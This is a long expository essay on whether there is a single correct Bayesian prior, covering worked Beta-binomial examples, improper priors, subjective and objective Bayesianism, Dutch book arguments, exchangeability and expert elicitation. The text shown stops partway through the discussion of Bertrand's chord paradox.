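# Is there a single correct prior? How Bayesian conclusions depend on where the analysis starts

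## What a prior is and what could make one correct

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that uses probability to measure uncertainty. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the figure describes how sure someone is, or ought to be, because tomorrow comes only once. Probability can also mean a frequency, such as the share of tosses on which a coin lands heads in the long run. Frequentist statisticians use only this second meaning. They treat an unknown quantity, such as a drug's recovery rate, as fixed and assign probabilities only to the data that repeated studies would produce. Bayesians assign probabilities to the unknown quantity as well.

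A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity (the parameter) that does not take the new data into account. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior. Two analysts who have the same data but start from different priors can reach different posteriors, and sometimes opposite conclusions. Bayesians have long disagreed about whether one of the two must have started from the wrong prior, and about what "wrong" would mean.

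### Bayes' theorem

The rule that turns a prior into a posterior is Bayes' theorem. For a parameter θ and data y, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, write it as

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the prior and p(y | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the parameter had the value θ. The integral in the denominator adds up prior times likelihood over every possible value of θ. Dividing by it only scales the posterior to total one, so the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood.

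Suppose doctors give a new treatment to ten patients and seven recover, and suppose, unrealistically, that the true recovery rate can only be 30%, 50% or 70%. The probability of seven recoveries in ten is 0.009 if the rate is 30%, 0.117 if it is 50% and 0.267 if it is 70%. An analyst who gave the three rates equal prior probability multiplies each figure by one third, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives updated probabilities of 2%, 30% and 68%. A more doubtful analyst, who began with 60% on the lowest rate, 30% on the middle one and 10% on the highest, arrives at 8%, 52% and 40%. The doubtful analyst's probability for the lowest rate has fallen from 60% to 8%, but this analyst still thinks a rate of 50% is the most likely, while the first analyst favours 70%.

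The posterior allows direct statements about the parameter. For example, a 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Many ranges do, so analysts usually choose either the one that leaves out 2.5% at each end or the shortest one. A frequentist 95% confidence interval looks similar, but its 95% is how often the procedure would capture the true value over many repeated studies.

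### Seven recoveries in ten

A real recovery rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior has to be a curve. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of curves for a rate. Beta(a, b) has height proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) at rate θ, and its mean is a/(a+b). The likelihood of seven recoveries and three failures is proportional to θ^7 × (1−θ)^3. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a+7, b+3).

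Suppose three analysts choose different priors. One uses Beta(1,1), which is flat and treats all rates alike. Another uses Beta(20,20), which is concentrated near one half. The third is pessimistic about new treatments and uses Beta(2,8), which has a mean of 0.2.

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate exceeds one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | Beta(8,4) | 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.89 |
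| Beta(20,20) | Beta(27,23) | 0.54 | 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Beta(2,8) | Beta(9,11) | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.67 | 0.32 |

If a hospital wanted to adopt the treatment when it probably cures more than half of patients, it would adopt it under the flat prior or Beta(20,20) and reject it under the pessimist's prior. If the hospital required a probability of at least 80%, it would adopt the treatment only under the flat prior. All three analysts have applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same ten patients.

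Rearranging the posterior mean makes the source of the difference plain. With n patients, of whom y recover, the posterior mean is

[(a+b)/(a+b+n)] × prior mean + [n/(a+b+n)] × (y/n)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed recovery rate, with weights proportional to a+b for the prior and n for the data. With n = 10, a Beta(20,20) prior gets 40/50 of the weight, so the posterior mean is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54. A Beta(2,8) prior gets half the weight, so the posterior mean is 0.45, midway between 0.2 and 0.7.

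A Beta(a, b) prior can be read as the results of a + b imagined earlier patients, of whom a recovered. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1950 that every prior should be readable as the result of a hypothetical past experiment. Beta(20,20) stands for forty earlier patients, half of whom recovered, and Beta(2,8) for ten, of whom two recovered. The total a + b is called the effective prior sample size. Someone who thinks about 10% of patients recover on placebo, and is as confident as ten observations would justify, can therefore set a = 1 and b = 9. In a simulated skin-disease trial with 300 patients, Polson and Sokolov put ten imagined patients at each of two doses. Compared with a flat prior, the estimated response rates moved by at most 0.3 percentage points and the credible intervals narrowed by 3 to 6%. Forty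 imagined patients would have much more influence in a trial with only ten real ones.

The imagined observations in a beta prior can be counted in more than one way. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a paper on turning verbal statements of belief into priors, equates Beta(5,5) with four heads and four tails, while Polson and Sokolov's count gives five of each. Neither is a mistake. The first count treats the flat prior, Beta(1,1), as the state of having seen nothing. The second starts from Beta(0,0), so the flat prior already contains one imagined recovery and one imagined failure. Arithmetic alone does not settle which starting point really represents having seen nothing.

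The likelihood is an assumption too, so it may seem unfair to blame the prior for the disagreement. All three analysts assumed that patients recover independently of one another and with the same probability. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, report the argument that every statistical method, Bayesian or not, requires subjective choices. They also explain that people single out the prior because, unlike the model for the data, it cannot be determined for sure even with unlimited data. With enough patients, the analysts could learn whether recoveries cluster and what this treatment's recovery rate is. But they would learn almost nothing from that one rate about which distribution they should have used for it beforehand.

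### Measurements with normal errors

The same averaging appears when the parameter is a quantity such as the average fall in blood pressure that a drug produces. Let the prior be a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ and variance τ², and let the study produce an estimate ȳ with standard error s. The posterior is then also normal, with

mean = (μ/τ² + ȳ/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)  and  variance = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

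The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision, which is one over the variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the two precisions. Suppose the prior puts the fall at 2 units with a standard deviation of 2, and a small trial finds 8 with a standard error of 4. The precisions are 1/4 and 1/16, so the prior gets four fifths of the weight and the posterior mean is 3.2. With sixteen times as many patients, the standard error would drop to 1 and the posterior mean would be 6.8. Large samples usually shrink the differences between analysts in this way.

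Under this formula, the posterior precision does not depend on whether the prior and the data agree. A prior centred on 0 and an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, combine into a posterior centred on 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The analyst ends up nearly certain that the value is close to 5, which neither the prior nor the data made plausible. This happens because the prior is normal. Sosa and colleagues show that under a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the posterior mean stays within a fixed distance of the sample mean however far away the prior's centre lies. Two analysts can therefore use priors with the same centre and spread and still reach different answers when the data are surprising.

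### Flat and improper priors

An analyst who wants the prior to have as little effect as possible may choose a flat one. This works for a recovery rate, since a flat line between 0 and 1 can enclose an area of one, as a probability distribution requires. But a fall in blood pressure has no natural limits, and a flat line over all real numbers encloses an infinite area. Statisticians call such a prior improper because it is not a probability distribution.

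A flat prior often works even though the area under it is infinite. Its height multiplies both the top and the bottom of Bayes' theorem, so it cancels, and the posterior is valid as long as the integral on the bottom is finite. For normal data with a flat prior on the mean, the integral is finite and the posterior is a normal curve centred on the sample mean. The weighted average gives the same result as the prior precision shrinks to zero, because all the weight then goes to the data.

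A flat prior sometimes gives no posterior. Sosa and colleagues give the example of a single patient who either recovers or does not, with a flat prior on the log-odds of recovery, log(θ/(1−θ)), where θ is the recovery rate. The log-odds run from minus to plus infinity. If the patient recovers, the likelihood rises towards one as the log-odds increase, so the area under it is infinite and there is no posterior. The same happens in the other direction if the patient does not recover. A flat prior on θ itself gives a valid posterior from the same patient.

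A flat prior on the log-odds is the same as Beta(0,0), which corresponds to zero imagined patients. It becomes usable once the data include at least one recovery and one failure. With seven recoveries in ten patients, it gives a Beta(7,3) posterior, with a mean of 0.70 and a probability of 0.91 that the recovery rate exceeds one half. An analyst who wants a flat prior therefore still has to choose which quantity it should be flat over.

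Improper priors also cause trouble when an analyst compares hypotheses instead of estimating a parameter. If only one of two hypotheses has an improper prior, the arbitrary height of the line no longer cancels and can determine the result.

### Three views of what a prior is for

Since the theorem accepts any of these starting points, a reason for preferring one has to come from outside it, and what counts as a reason depends on what the prior is for. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) consider a case where the choice matters, a meta-analysis that pools only a few studies of the same question. The analysis needs a prior for the heterogeneity, the amount by which the true effect varies from study to study, and two or three studies contain little information about that. With fewer than three, a flat prior on the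 heterogeneity does not yield a posterior.

Röver and colleagues describe three views of the prior. On the epistemic view, the prior represents the state of information apart from the data, and is one of the analysis's assumptions, like independence or a normal likelihood. On the regularisation view, the prior should exclude absurd values, which can otherwise dominate the posterior when data are sparse, while leaving the data as much influence as possible. On the pragmatic view, it doesn't matter where the prior came from, and the estimates are judged by their operating characteristics, meaning how the procedure would perform over many repetitions. Röver and colleagues think the epistemic view is the most useful for arriving at a prior, and that there are probably other views.

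One prior can meet more than one of these standards. For two trials of a drug in children after liver transplantation, the data alone were compatible with no heterogeneity and also with enormous values, such as 10 or 20 on a scale where 1 already means that the effects in two randomly chosen studies typically differ by a factor of 2.6. Röver and colleagues chose a prior that put most of its weight below 1. They could defend it as information, because a large collection of earlier meta-analyses had suggested a typical value of 0.28, or equally as a restraint, because it kept out values like 10 and 20. A pragmatist would have asked how often intervals built with it cover the truth. The posterior for the heterogeneity was very similar to the prior, so the conclusion about heterogeneity depended mostly on whatever justified the prior.

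They then stress that "there is not necessarily a single 'correct' prior". Different priors base the inference on different preconditions, and the choice depends on which information an analyst is willing to use. They add that the posterior's meaning depends partly on the prior. This is sound practical advice, but it is compatible with the view that reason determines the prior, because someone who holds that view can agree that analysts with different information should start from different priors. The harder question is whether two analysts with exactly the same information may start from different priors, and they don't address it.

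### Four senses of "correct"

Calling a prior "correct" can mean at least four different things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

A prior may be correct because reason requires it. On this view, a person's information, or lack of it, determines the prior, and anyone with the same information who uses a different prior has made an error. Philosophers who hold this view are called objective Bayesians. D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and meaning of subjective probability*, quotes an opponent who says that two people with the same prior information must assign the same prior probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, objective Bayesians accept a norm of freedom from bias. Roughly, people should spread their belief evenly over certain possibilities unless they have a reason not to. In the recovery example, the obvious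 candidate is Beta(1,1), and Beta(0,0) is an awkward alternative.

A prior may also be correct because it accurately represents what somebody believes. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, meaning at least that it obeys the rules of probability. Beta(20,20) is then right for an analyst who really is that sure of a rate near one half, and Beta(2,8) is right for the pessimist. People can still misreport their opinions or hold opinions that are inconsistent with each other, and D'Agostini objects strongly to critics who treat "subjective" as a synonym for "arbitrary". But a prior can accurately represent a bad belief, and Gelman and Hennig note that subjective priors often turn out to be overconfident.

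In some problems a prior can equal a real frequency. If the new treatment is one of several hundred similar compounds whose recovery rates follow a Beta(2,8) distribution, then the pessimist's prior accurately describes those compounds. Anyone with records of the other compounds could check this. The difficulty is then deciding which compounds belong in the group. *Sampling from a Bayesian Menu* (2011), a comment on Bayesian methods in public policy, makes a similar point about informative priors in drug regulation, where the main debate is over which earlier trials are relevant.

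Finally, a prior may be correct in the sense that it works well in use. The intervals it produces may contain the true value about as often as they should, its estimates may have small errors, or it may prevent absurd results. The regularisation and pragmatic views both fall under this sense. Which priors work depends on the task, and several may work for the same one. The word "objective" can mislead here, because *Sampling from a Bayesian Menu* uses it for this sense. Its objective Bayesian need not believe the prior and treats it as a generic device for getting inferences with good frequency properties, whereas the encyclopedia's objective Bayesian wants the prior that an unbiased person ought to have.

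Whether more than one of the figures 0.89, 0.72 and 0.32 can be right therefore depends on what makes a prior correct. If a prior is a report of belief, all three can be right. At most one can be right if the prior is meant to match the spread of rates in one definite group of treatments, or if only one prior is rational for each body of information. If priors are judged by their results, the answer depends on which mistakes we decide matter most.

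### An old disagreement

Statisticians disagreed about which prior to start from almost from the beginning. In *An Essay toward solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, published in 1763 after his death, Bayes wanted a way to judge the probability of an event when one knows only how often it has happened and failed. He used a flat prior, under which every count of recoveries in ten patients, from none to ten, is equally probable in advance. According to Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, Bayes argued for this prior by analogy with a billiard table and from the probabilities of the possible results. Laplace, who had not seen Bayes's paper, used the same prior in 1774 but justified it by indifference between the possible values. Boole, Venn and Chrystal attacked indifference priors in the nineteenth century, and Karl Pearson, who kept Laplace's method,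 argued that past experience should help to set the prior. In *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?* (2006), Fienberg, a subjectivist, compared the continuing search for an objective prior to the search for the Holy Grail and called it fruitless.

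## The prior as one person's degrees of belief

Fienberg belonged to a school of statisticians who treat every probability as somebody's degree of belief. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out the theory in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. The economist John Maynard Keynes had argued that logic fixes how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Ramsey could not find any such logical relations in his own thinking, and proposed measuring belief by the odds at which a person would bet.

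The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached much the same theory independently and gave its best-known statement in 1937. He liked to say that probability does not exist, meaning that it does not exist outside people's minds. In his 1974 preface, quoted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he wrote that probabilistic reasoning "merely stems from our being uncertain about something". The uncertainty might concern the future, a forgotten event in the past or a calculation that nobody has bothered to do.

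In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage derived a person's degrees of belief from their choices. He imagined a person choosing between acts whose results depend on something unknown, and set out axioms for those choices, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one probability distribution, combined with a scale of how much the person values each result, accounts for them. An observer could then in principle work out the person's prior by watching what they choose.

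### The Dutch book argument

Bayes' theorem follows from the rules of probability, so subjectivists need a reason why degrees of belief should obey those rules. Their best-known reason is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose a doctor is 75% sure that the next patient will recover and 30% sure that the patient will not (the figures come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the doctor is willing to pay prices for bets that match these beliefs, a bookmaker can sell the doctor a bet on each outcome and profit whatever happens.

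| Ticket | Patient recovers | Patient does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $100 on recovery, costs $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Pays $100 on no recovery, costs $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Both together | −$5 | −$5 |

Had the two beliefs added up to 90% instead of 105%, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the doctor for $90 and collected $100. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, breaks the general argument into four premises:

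1. Your degrees of belief match your betting prices.
2. If your betting prices break the rules of probability, a Dutch book exists at those prices.
3. If a Dutch book exists at your prices, you are open to a certain loss.
4. If you are open to a certain loss, you are irrational.

The conclusion is that anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability is irrational. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved a companion result in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the rules. The conclusion needs this result too, because otherwise people who obey the rules might be just as exposed as people who break them. Hájek compares leaving it out to warning people that they will die if they break some rule, when everyone who keeps it will die too.

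Critics of the first premise point out that the prices people accept for bets can differ from their degrees of belief. A person who hates gambling may refuse a cheap bet on something almost certain. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly accept terrible odds for a chance of getting it. Subjectivists can replace dollars with units of value to the person, but they usually define those units through a theorem like Savage's. Hájek notes that such a theorem already gives an argument for obeying the rules of probability, so the betting argument adds little.

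The second premise is a mathematical theorem, and nobody disputes the proof. But the theorem assumes that a person has one exact price for every bet, at which the person would equally well buy or sell. Someone might instead pay at most $40 for a betting ticket and sell it for no less than $60. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg gave a famous reason to doubt that people always have exact probabilities. In his example, a ball is drawn from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they find black less probable than red, and the second suggests that they find it more probable, so no single probability distribution fits both.

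The objection to the third premise is that finding each bet acceptable does not commit anyone to taking all of them, because one bet can change the value of another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who has already bought a high-stakes bet that she will buy no more bets today, and therefore refuses every further offer, however good. The doctor in the example could also buy the first ticket, notice what the bookmaker was doing and decline the second.

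Many philosophers object to the fourth premise because they see losing money as a practical misfortune, whereas the argument was supposed to reveal a fault in the beliefs themselves. David Christensen gives the example, which Hájek repeats, of a police force that tortures everyone who breaks the rules of probability. People would then have an excellent reason to obey the rules, but the threat would not show that the rules describe good reasoning. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) goes further and rejects the whole practice of judging beliefs by the choices they lead to.

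Ramsey answered some of this by treating the bookmaker as only an illustration of an inconsistency that already exists. The doctor values the two tickets together at $105, although they are worth exactly $100 in every case. On this reading, the argument doesn't need real bookmakers or real losses. It still assumes that a pair of bets is worth the sum of their separate values, which Schwarz's example challenges. That assumption seems reasonable for small, unrelated bets, and the argument is most convincing there.

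In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument that doesn't rely on bets. If a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the error of a belief can be measured by its squared distance from the truth. The doctor's beliefs of 0.75 and 0.30 have a total error of 0.1525 if the patient recovers and 1.0525 if not. Beliefs of 0.725 and 0.275 would have errors of 0.15125 and 1.05125, so they are slightly more accurate either way. Joyce proved that for any beliefs that break the rules of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever turns out to be true, provided that the measure of error satisfies certain conditions. Critics have mostly attacked these conditions.

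### What coherence leaves open

All three analysts in the recovery example are coherent, meaning their beliefs obey the rules of probability, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from any one of them. But a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by trading with two of them. Before any data arrive, the analyst with the flat prior would pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next patient recovers, and the pessimist would sell that ticket for $20. A bookmaker who buys from the pessimist and sells to the other analyst makes $30 for certain. This doesn't show that either analyst is irrational, because two people can disagree without either being inconsistent.

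Christensen used the same point against a second Dutch book argument, David Lewis's argument that people should update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Lewis proved that a bookmaker who places bets both before and after the evidence arrives can exploit anyone who plans to update in another way. Christensen replied that a person's beliefs on Monday and on Friday may differ, much as a husband's and a wife's may, without anyone being irrational. The reply is less persuasive when the person has learned nothing in between except the new evidence. Still, fewer philosophers accept the argument for updating than the one for coherence at a single time.

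Coherence does not require people to become more confident of seeing what they have seen before. After seeing a hundred black ravens and no others, one coherent person may become more confident that the next will be black, and another less confident. Losing confidence makes sense when drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, because each black ball drawn leaves fewer behind. It looks perverse for ravens, but the rules of probability alone do not exclude it.

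### Exchangeable patients

De Finetti's view also makes it hard to see what a statistician's prior on an unknown recovery rate is about. If probability is only belief, there is no objective chance of recovery for that rate to represent.

His solution starts from beliefs about patients, who can be observed. Suppose a person thinks the order of recoveries and failures is irrelevant. That person gives the sequence recovery, recovery, failure the same probability as any reordering of it, such as failure, recovery, recovery. De Finetti called such a sequence exchangeable. Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent, since someone who sees the first few patients recover will usually become more hopeful about the next.

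De Finetti proved that if a person regards an endless sequence of patients as exchangeable, the probability of any particular sequence of n patients with y recoveries must have the form

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^y (1−θ)^(n−y) p(θ) dθ

for exactly one distribution p(θ) on the numbers from 0 to 1. (The distribution need not be a smooth curve, although the formula is written as if it were.) This is just what an analyst would compute by assuming that each patient recovers independently with an unknown probability θ and putting the prior p(θ) on it. The person also has to be certain that the proportion of recoveries will settle down to some value in the long run, and p(θ) describes the person's beliefs about that value. A subjectivist can therefore use the ordinary model and treat θ as a long-run proportion, with no objective chance behind it.

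The pessimist's Beta(2,8) prior can therefore be written as a set of beliefs about whether patients will recover. After y recoveries in n patients, the pessimist's probability that the next one recovers is (2+y)/(10+n). This gives 0.20 for the first patient, and 0.27 for the second if the first recovers. A recovery followed by a failure has probability 2/10 × 8/11, and a failure followed by a recovery has probability 8/10 × 2/11. Both are about 0.145, as exchangeability requires.

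The theorem requires an infinite exchangeable sequence. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball and someone draws both. The orders red-black and black-red are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But drawing two reds is impossible, and no distribution over θ can reproduce these probabilities. When the patients in a study are a small part of a very long exchangeable series, the formula holds approximately.

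Exchangeability is a judgement that can be wrong. The order of patients matters if surgeons improve with practice or if the sickest patients come first. Where the judgement is reasonable, it rules out the perverse response to ravens, because a person who regards an endless sequence as exchangeable cannot become less confident of another success after an unbroken run of them. But it places no restriction on p(θ). Someone who puts all the probability on θ = 0.5 is coherent, yet after a thousand recoveries in a row will still expect only half of future patients to recover.

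### Zero probabilities and known chances

If a prior gives a value zero probability, no data can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. Many subjectivists therefore add a rule that a person should not give zero probability to any real possibility. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as a recovery rate, the rule has to apply to ranges of values, because a smooth prior gives every exact value zero probability.

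Abner Shimony supported a rule of this kind in 1955 with a weaker type of Dutch book. A person who gives zero probability to all ten patients recovering would give away a ticket that pays out if they do, and so could lose but not gain. Hájek answers that someone who is certain they will not all recover has no reason to worry about the case in which they do. The rule also conflicts with Bayesian updating, which raises the probability of whatever a person learns to one and lowers the probability of its opposite to zero. The rule makes better sense as advice about where to start than as a requirement of consistency.

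Another common addition concerns known chances. Suppose a computer assigns each patient in a trial to the new treatment with a chance of one half. A doctor who knows this should be 50% sure that the next patient will get it. Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle. For a person with no other evidence yet, it states that

P(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

as long as the further information E is admissible, which roughly means that it tells the person nothing about A that overrides the chance. Facts about earlier patients are normally admissible. A look at the computer's list of future assignments is not. As with coherence, philosophers have defended the principle by a Dutch book argument, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out.

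When people do not know the chance of an event, the Principal Principle requires them to average the possible chances, weighting each by how strongly they believe in it, but does not specify the weights. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* distinguishes moderate subjective Bayesians, who accept the principle but no rule of even-handedness, from radical ones, who reject both.

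James Hawthorne and three colleagues argued in 2015 that the moderate position is inconsistent. They claimed that the Principal Principle, together with some natural assumptions about admissible evidence, forces a person to give probability one half to certain statements they know nothing about. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* argues that one of these assumptions is false. For someone with no evidence about whether a sample of uranium will decay in the next hour, the chance of decay could be anything from 0 to 1. That person can start from a probability other than one half and still follow the Principal Principle, so moderates can keep their position.

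De Finetti did not believe in objective chances, but he did not need to reject the practice. If someone regards patients as exchangeable, the formula above already implies that their probability that a patient will recover, given a long-run recovery proportion of 0.3, is 0.3.

### Asking experts

If a prior is a report of belief, an analyst can get one by asking someone what they believe, which statisticians call elicitation. People find it hard to draw a probability curve, so the analyst usually asks for a few points on it. Suppose an expert thinks the recovery rate is as likely to be below 18% as above it, and would bet at even odds that it lies between 11% and 27%. A Beta(2,8) curve fits these answers closely. The analyst then tells the expert what else the curve implies, for example a 2% probability that the recovery rate is above 50%, and the expert can revise the answers if that seems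 wrong.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, extends this to groups. Experts read the same summary of the evidence, write down their judgements privately and then discuss their differences. Finally, they agree on what an impartial observer who had heard the discussion might reasonably believe. The result is often useful, but it no longer represents any one person's degrees of belief.

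People may also be sincere and badly wrong about how much they know. For *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven leading geotechnical engineers how much more soil would make an embankment on soft clay collapse. Each engineer also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. When the embankment failed, the true figure lay outside all seven ranges. If the ranges had been well judged, we would expect three or four to contain it. The engineers worked from the same information about the site and could all have gone wrong together, so one embankment proves little about any of them. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people give ranges that are too narrow.

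Analysts can correct for overconfidence by widening experts' ranges. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, instead scores experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows and gives more weight to those who do well. Either step makes sense if the aim is an accurate forecast, but is harder to justify if the prior only has to represent what the expert believes, because an overconfident expert's prior already does that.

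### The objections of Senn and Gelman

Critics often complain that subjective Bayesianism allows any coherent prior. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog gave the example of a prior for the length of his car centred on a million feet with a standard deviation of one foot. This prior is coherent, but a subjectivist can reply that nobody believes it, so it is false as a report of belief. The reply rules out invented priors but not foolish ones that people sincerely hold, as a coherent conspiracy theorist might.

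Gelman objects that, in an argument between scientists, if a prior by definition represents its owner's information, the owner can treat it as beyond refutation and has no reason to check it against the data. He would rather treat the prior as a model assumption that anyone may test. Bill Jefferys, an astronomer who took the subjectivist side in the exchange, answered that a prior can be inconsistent with the information it is supposed to reflect, and that critics may then say so. That is a fair answer when the information is public, but it helps less when the prior's owner appeals to experience that nobody else can inspect.

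The statistician Stephen Senn argues in *You May Believe You Are a Bayesian But You Are Probably Wrong* that de Finetti's approach is impossible to carry out, and Gelman agrees. If people could write down their beliefs as a prior, Gelman asks, why could they not look at the data and write down the posterior directly? One reader replied that people are bad at arithmetic and need Bayes' theorem to do the multiplication. Gelman responded that he thinks writing down the prior is as unrealistic as writing down the posterior, except in special cases such as tossing a coin.

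How serious this is depends on the size of the problem. For one recovery rate, an expert can give three points on a curve, and the reader's reply seems right because the calculation is harder than the judgement. A complete set of beliefs about ten related yes-or-no questions requires 1,023 separate numbers. No one has those ready, and an analyst who writes them down has mostly made them up by choosing a convenient formula.

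Gelman adds that many priors work well without describing anyone's beliefs. Suppose a bathroom scale has errors of about 0.1 kg, and the analyst's prior for a person's weight is a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. This prior gives a negative weight a probability of one half, yet the estimate is still accurate because the scale is so much more precise than the prior. Jefferys replied that the example works only for that reason. He suggested a baseball player with 15 hits in his first 45 attempts, an average of .333, when most players' averages are fairly close to .245. A prior that includes this knowledge gives a forecast of about .27, and Jefferys would happily bet on it against .333. Gelman accepts that such information is valuable but disputes that it has to take the form of a personal belief, and other players' averages are available to everyone.

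In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis: Principles and Practice* (2006), Michael Goldstein, a statistician at Durham University, argued that the subjective approach is the only feasible method for many important problems, such as forecasting a complicated physical system from an imperfect computer model, because there are too few data to do without expert judgement. Every analysis of such a problem depends on judgements, and a subjective analysis makes them explicit. Other people can then challenge a judgement, replace it with their own and see whether the conclusion changes. Goldstein also accepted that nobody can specify every belief in detail. He has developed methods that require only averages, variances and the strength of the relationships between quantities, instead of a full probability distribution.

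This is a good reply to the charge that subjective analysts hide their opinions, and a partial reply to Senn and Gelman. It works best when the prior is simple enough for an outsider to understand. Openness also gives no way to choose between judgements. Suppose two experts have explained all their reasons, and one still starts from Beta(2,8) and the other from Beta(20,20). An analyst who follows Goldstein can report both conclusions but has no grounds for calling either expert mistaken. An objective Bayesian would insist that at least one of them is mistaken if they have the same information.

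## Equal probability for equal ignorance

The physicist Edwin Jaynes built a theory of probability on the demand that two people with the same relevant information assign the same prior probabilities. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he wrote that consistency requires this. He agreed with frequentists that personal opinion belongs to psychology and has no place in applied statistics. He wanted rules that turn a body of information into the same prior, whoever applies them.

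The oldest such rule is the principle of indifference. Laplace computed probabilities by counting equally possible cases, and Keynes gave the principle its name and usual form in 1921. If we know no reason to favour any of several alternatives, they are equally probable relative to what we know. Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, quotes an example from Jakob Bernoulli. Three ships leave port, and news arrives that one of them has sunk. Someone who knows nothing more should give each ship a one-third probability of having sunk. Someone who remembers that one ship was rotten and had an inexperienced captain has reason to suspect it.

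Jaynes's demand supports the principle in simple cases. Suppose we know only that exactly one of two drugs, A and B, works, and an analyst gives A a probability of 0.7. If someone swaps the labels, the analyst has the same information as before and so should give 0.7 to the drug now labelled A, which used to be B. Both drugs would then have a probability of 0.7, which is impossible because exactly one works. Only a probability of one half for each drug avoids this contradiction.

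A subjectivist can reply that the analyst has a hunch about the first drug, whatever its label, and that coherence allows hunches. Jaynes would not count a hunch without evidence as information. So the argument mainly persuades people who already think a prior should reflect only evidence. It also needs a list of alternatives that everyone accepts, and many problems lack one.

### The cube factory

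The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the standard counterexample in 1989. A factory makes cubes with sides of at most 2 cm, and we know nothing else about them. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm?

| Quantity spread evenly | Possible range | Range for sides up to 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
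| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

A cube's sides are at most 1 cm long exactly when its faces are at most 1 cm² in area and its volume is at most 1 cm³. The three rows therefore give different probabilities to the same event. Someone who knows nothing about the sides knows nothing about the areas or volumes either, so the principle seems to require all three answers.

Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, discusses a factory that makes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm. The probability that a side is at least 2 cm is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over length, 5/8 if we spread it over area, and 19/26 if we spread it over volume. One response is to look for a quantity that gives the same answer however we describe the cubes. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the length gives log(3/2)/log 3, or about 0.37. The logarithms of area and volume give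 the same answer because they are two and three times the logarithm of the length, and these factors cancel.

The usual reason for choosing the logarithm is that the answer should not depend on the unit of measurement, but that is already a judgement about which changes leave the problem the same. For some quantities, such as position along a road, the starting point of the scale seems arbitrary too. Indifference to the starting point requires a flat prior, and no prior is indifferent to both the unit and the starting point. The logarithm also fails in van Fraassen's own factory, where sides can be as small as we like. It then has no lower limit, so the prior is improper and puts infinite weight on tiny cubes.

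Roger White, who defends the principle, suggests that the puzzle may show only that we cannot always tell which cases our evidence supports equally. He may be right, but then the principle gives no probability in the cases where we wanted one.

### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a similar puzzle in 1889. Draw a chord at random across a circle. What is the probability that it is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle? A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. Bertrand gave three ways of spreading the possibilities evenly:

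- Fix one end of the chord and spread its direction evenly over the 180° available. The chord is long enough for 60° of them, so the probability is 1/3.
- Spread the midpoint evenly along a radius. Half of the radius gives a long enough chord, so the probability is 1/2.
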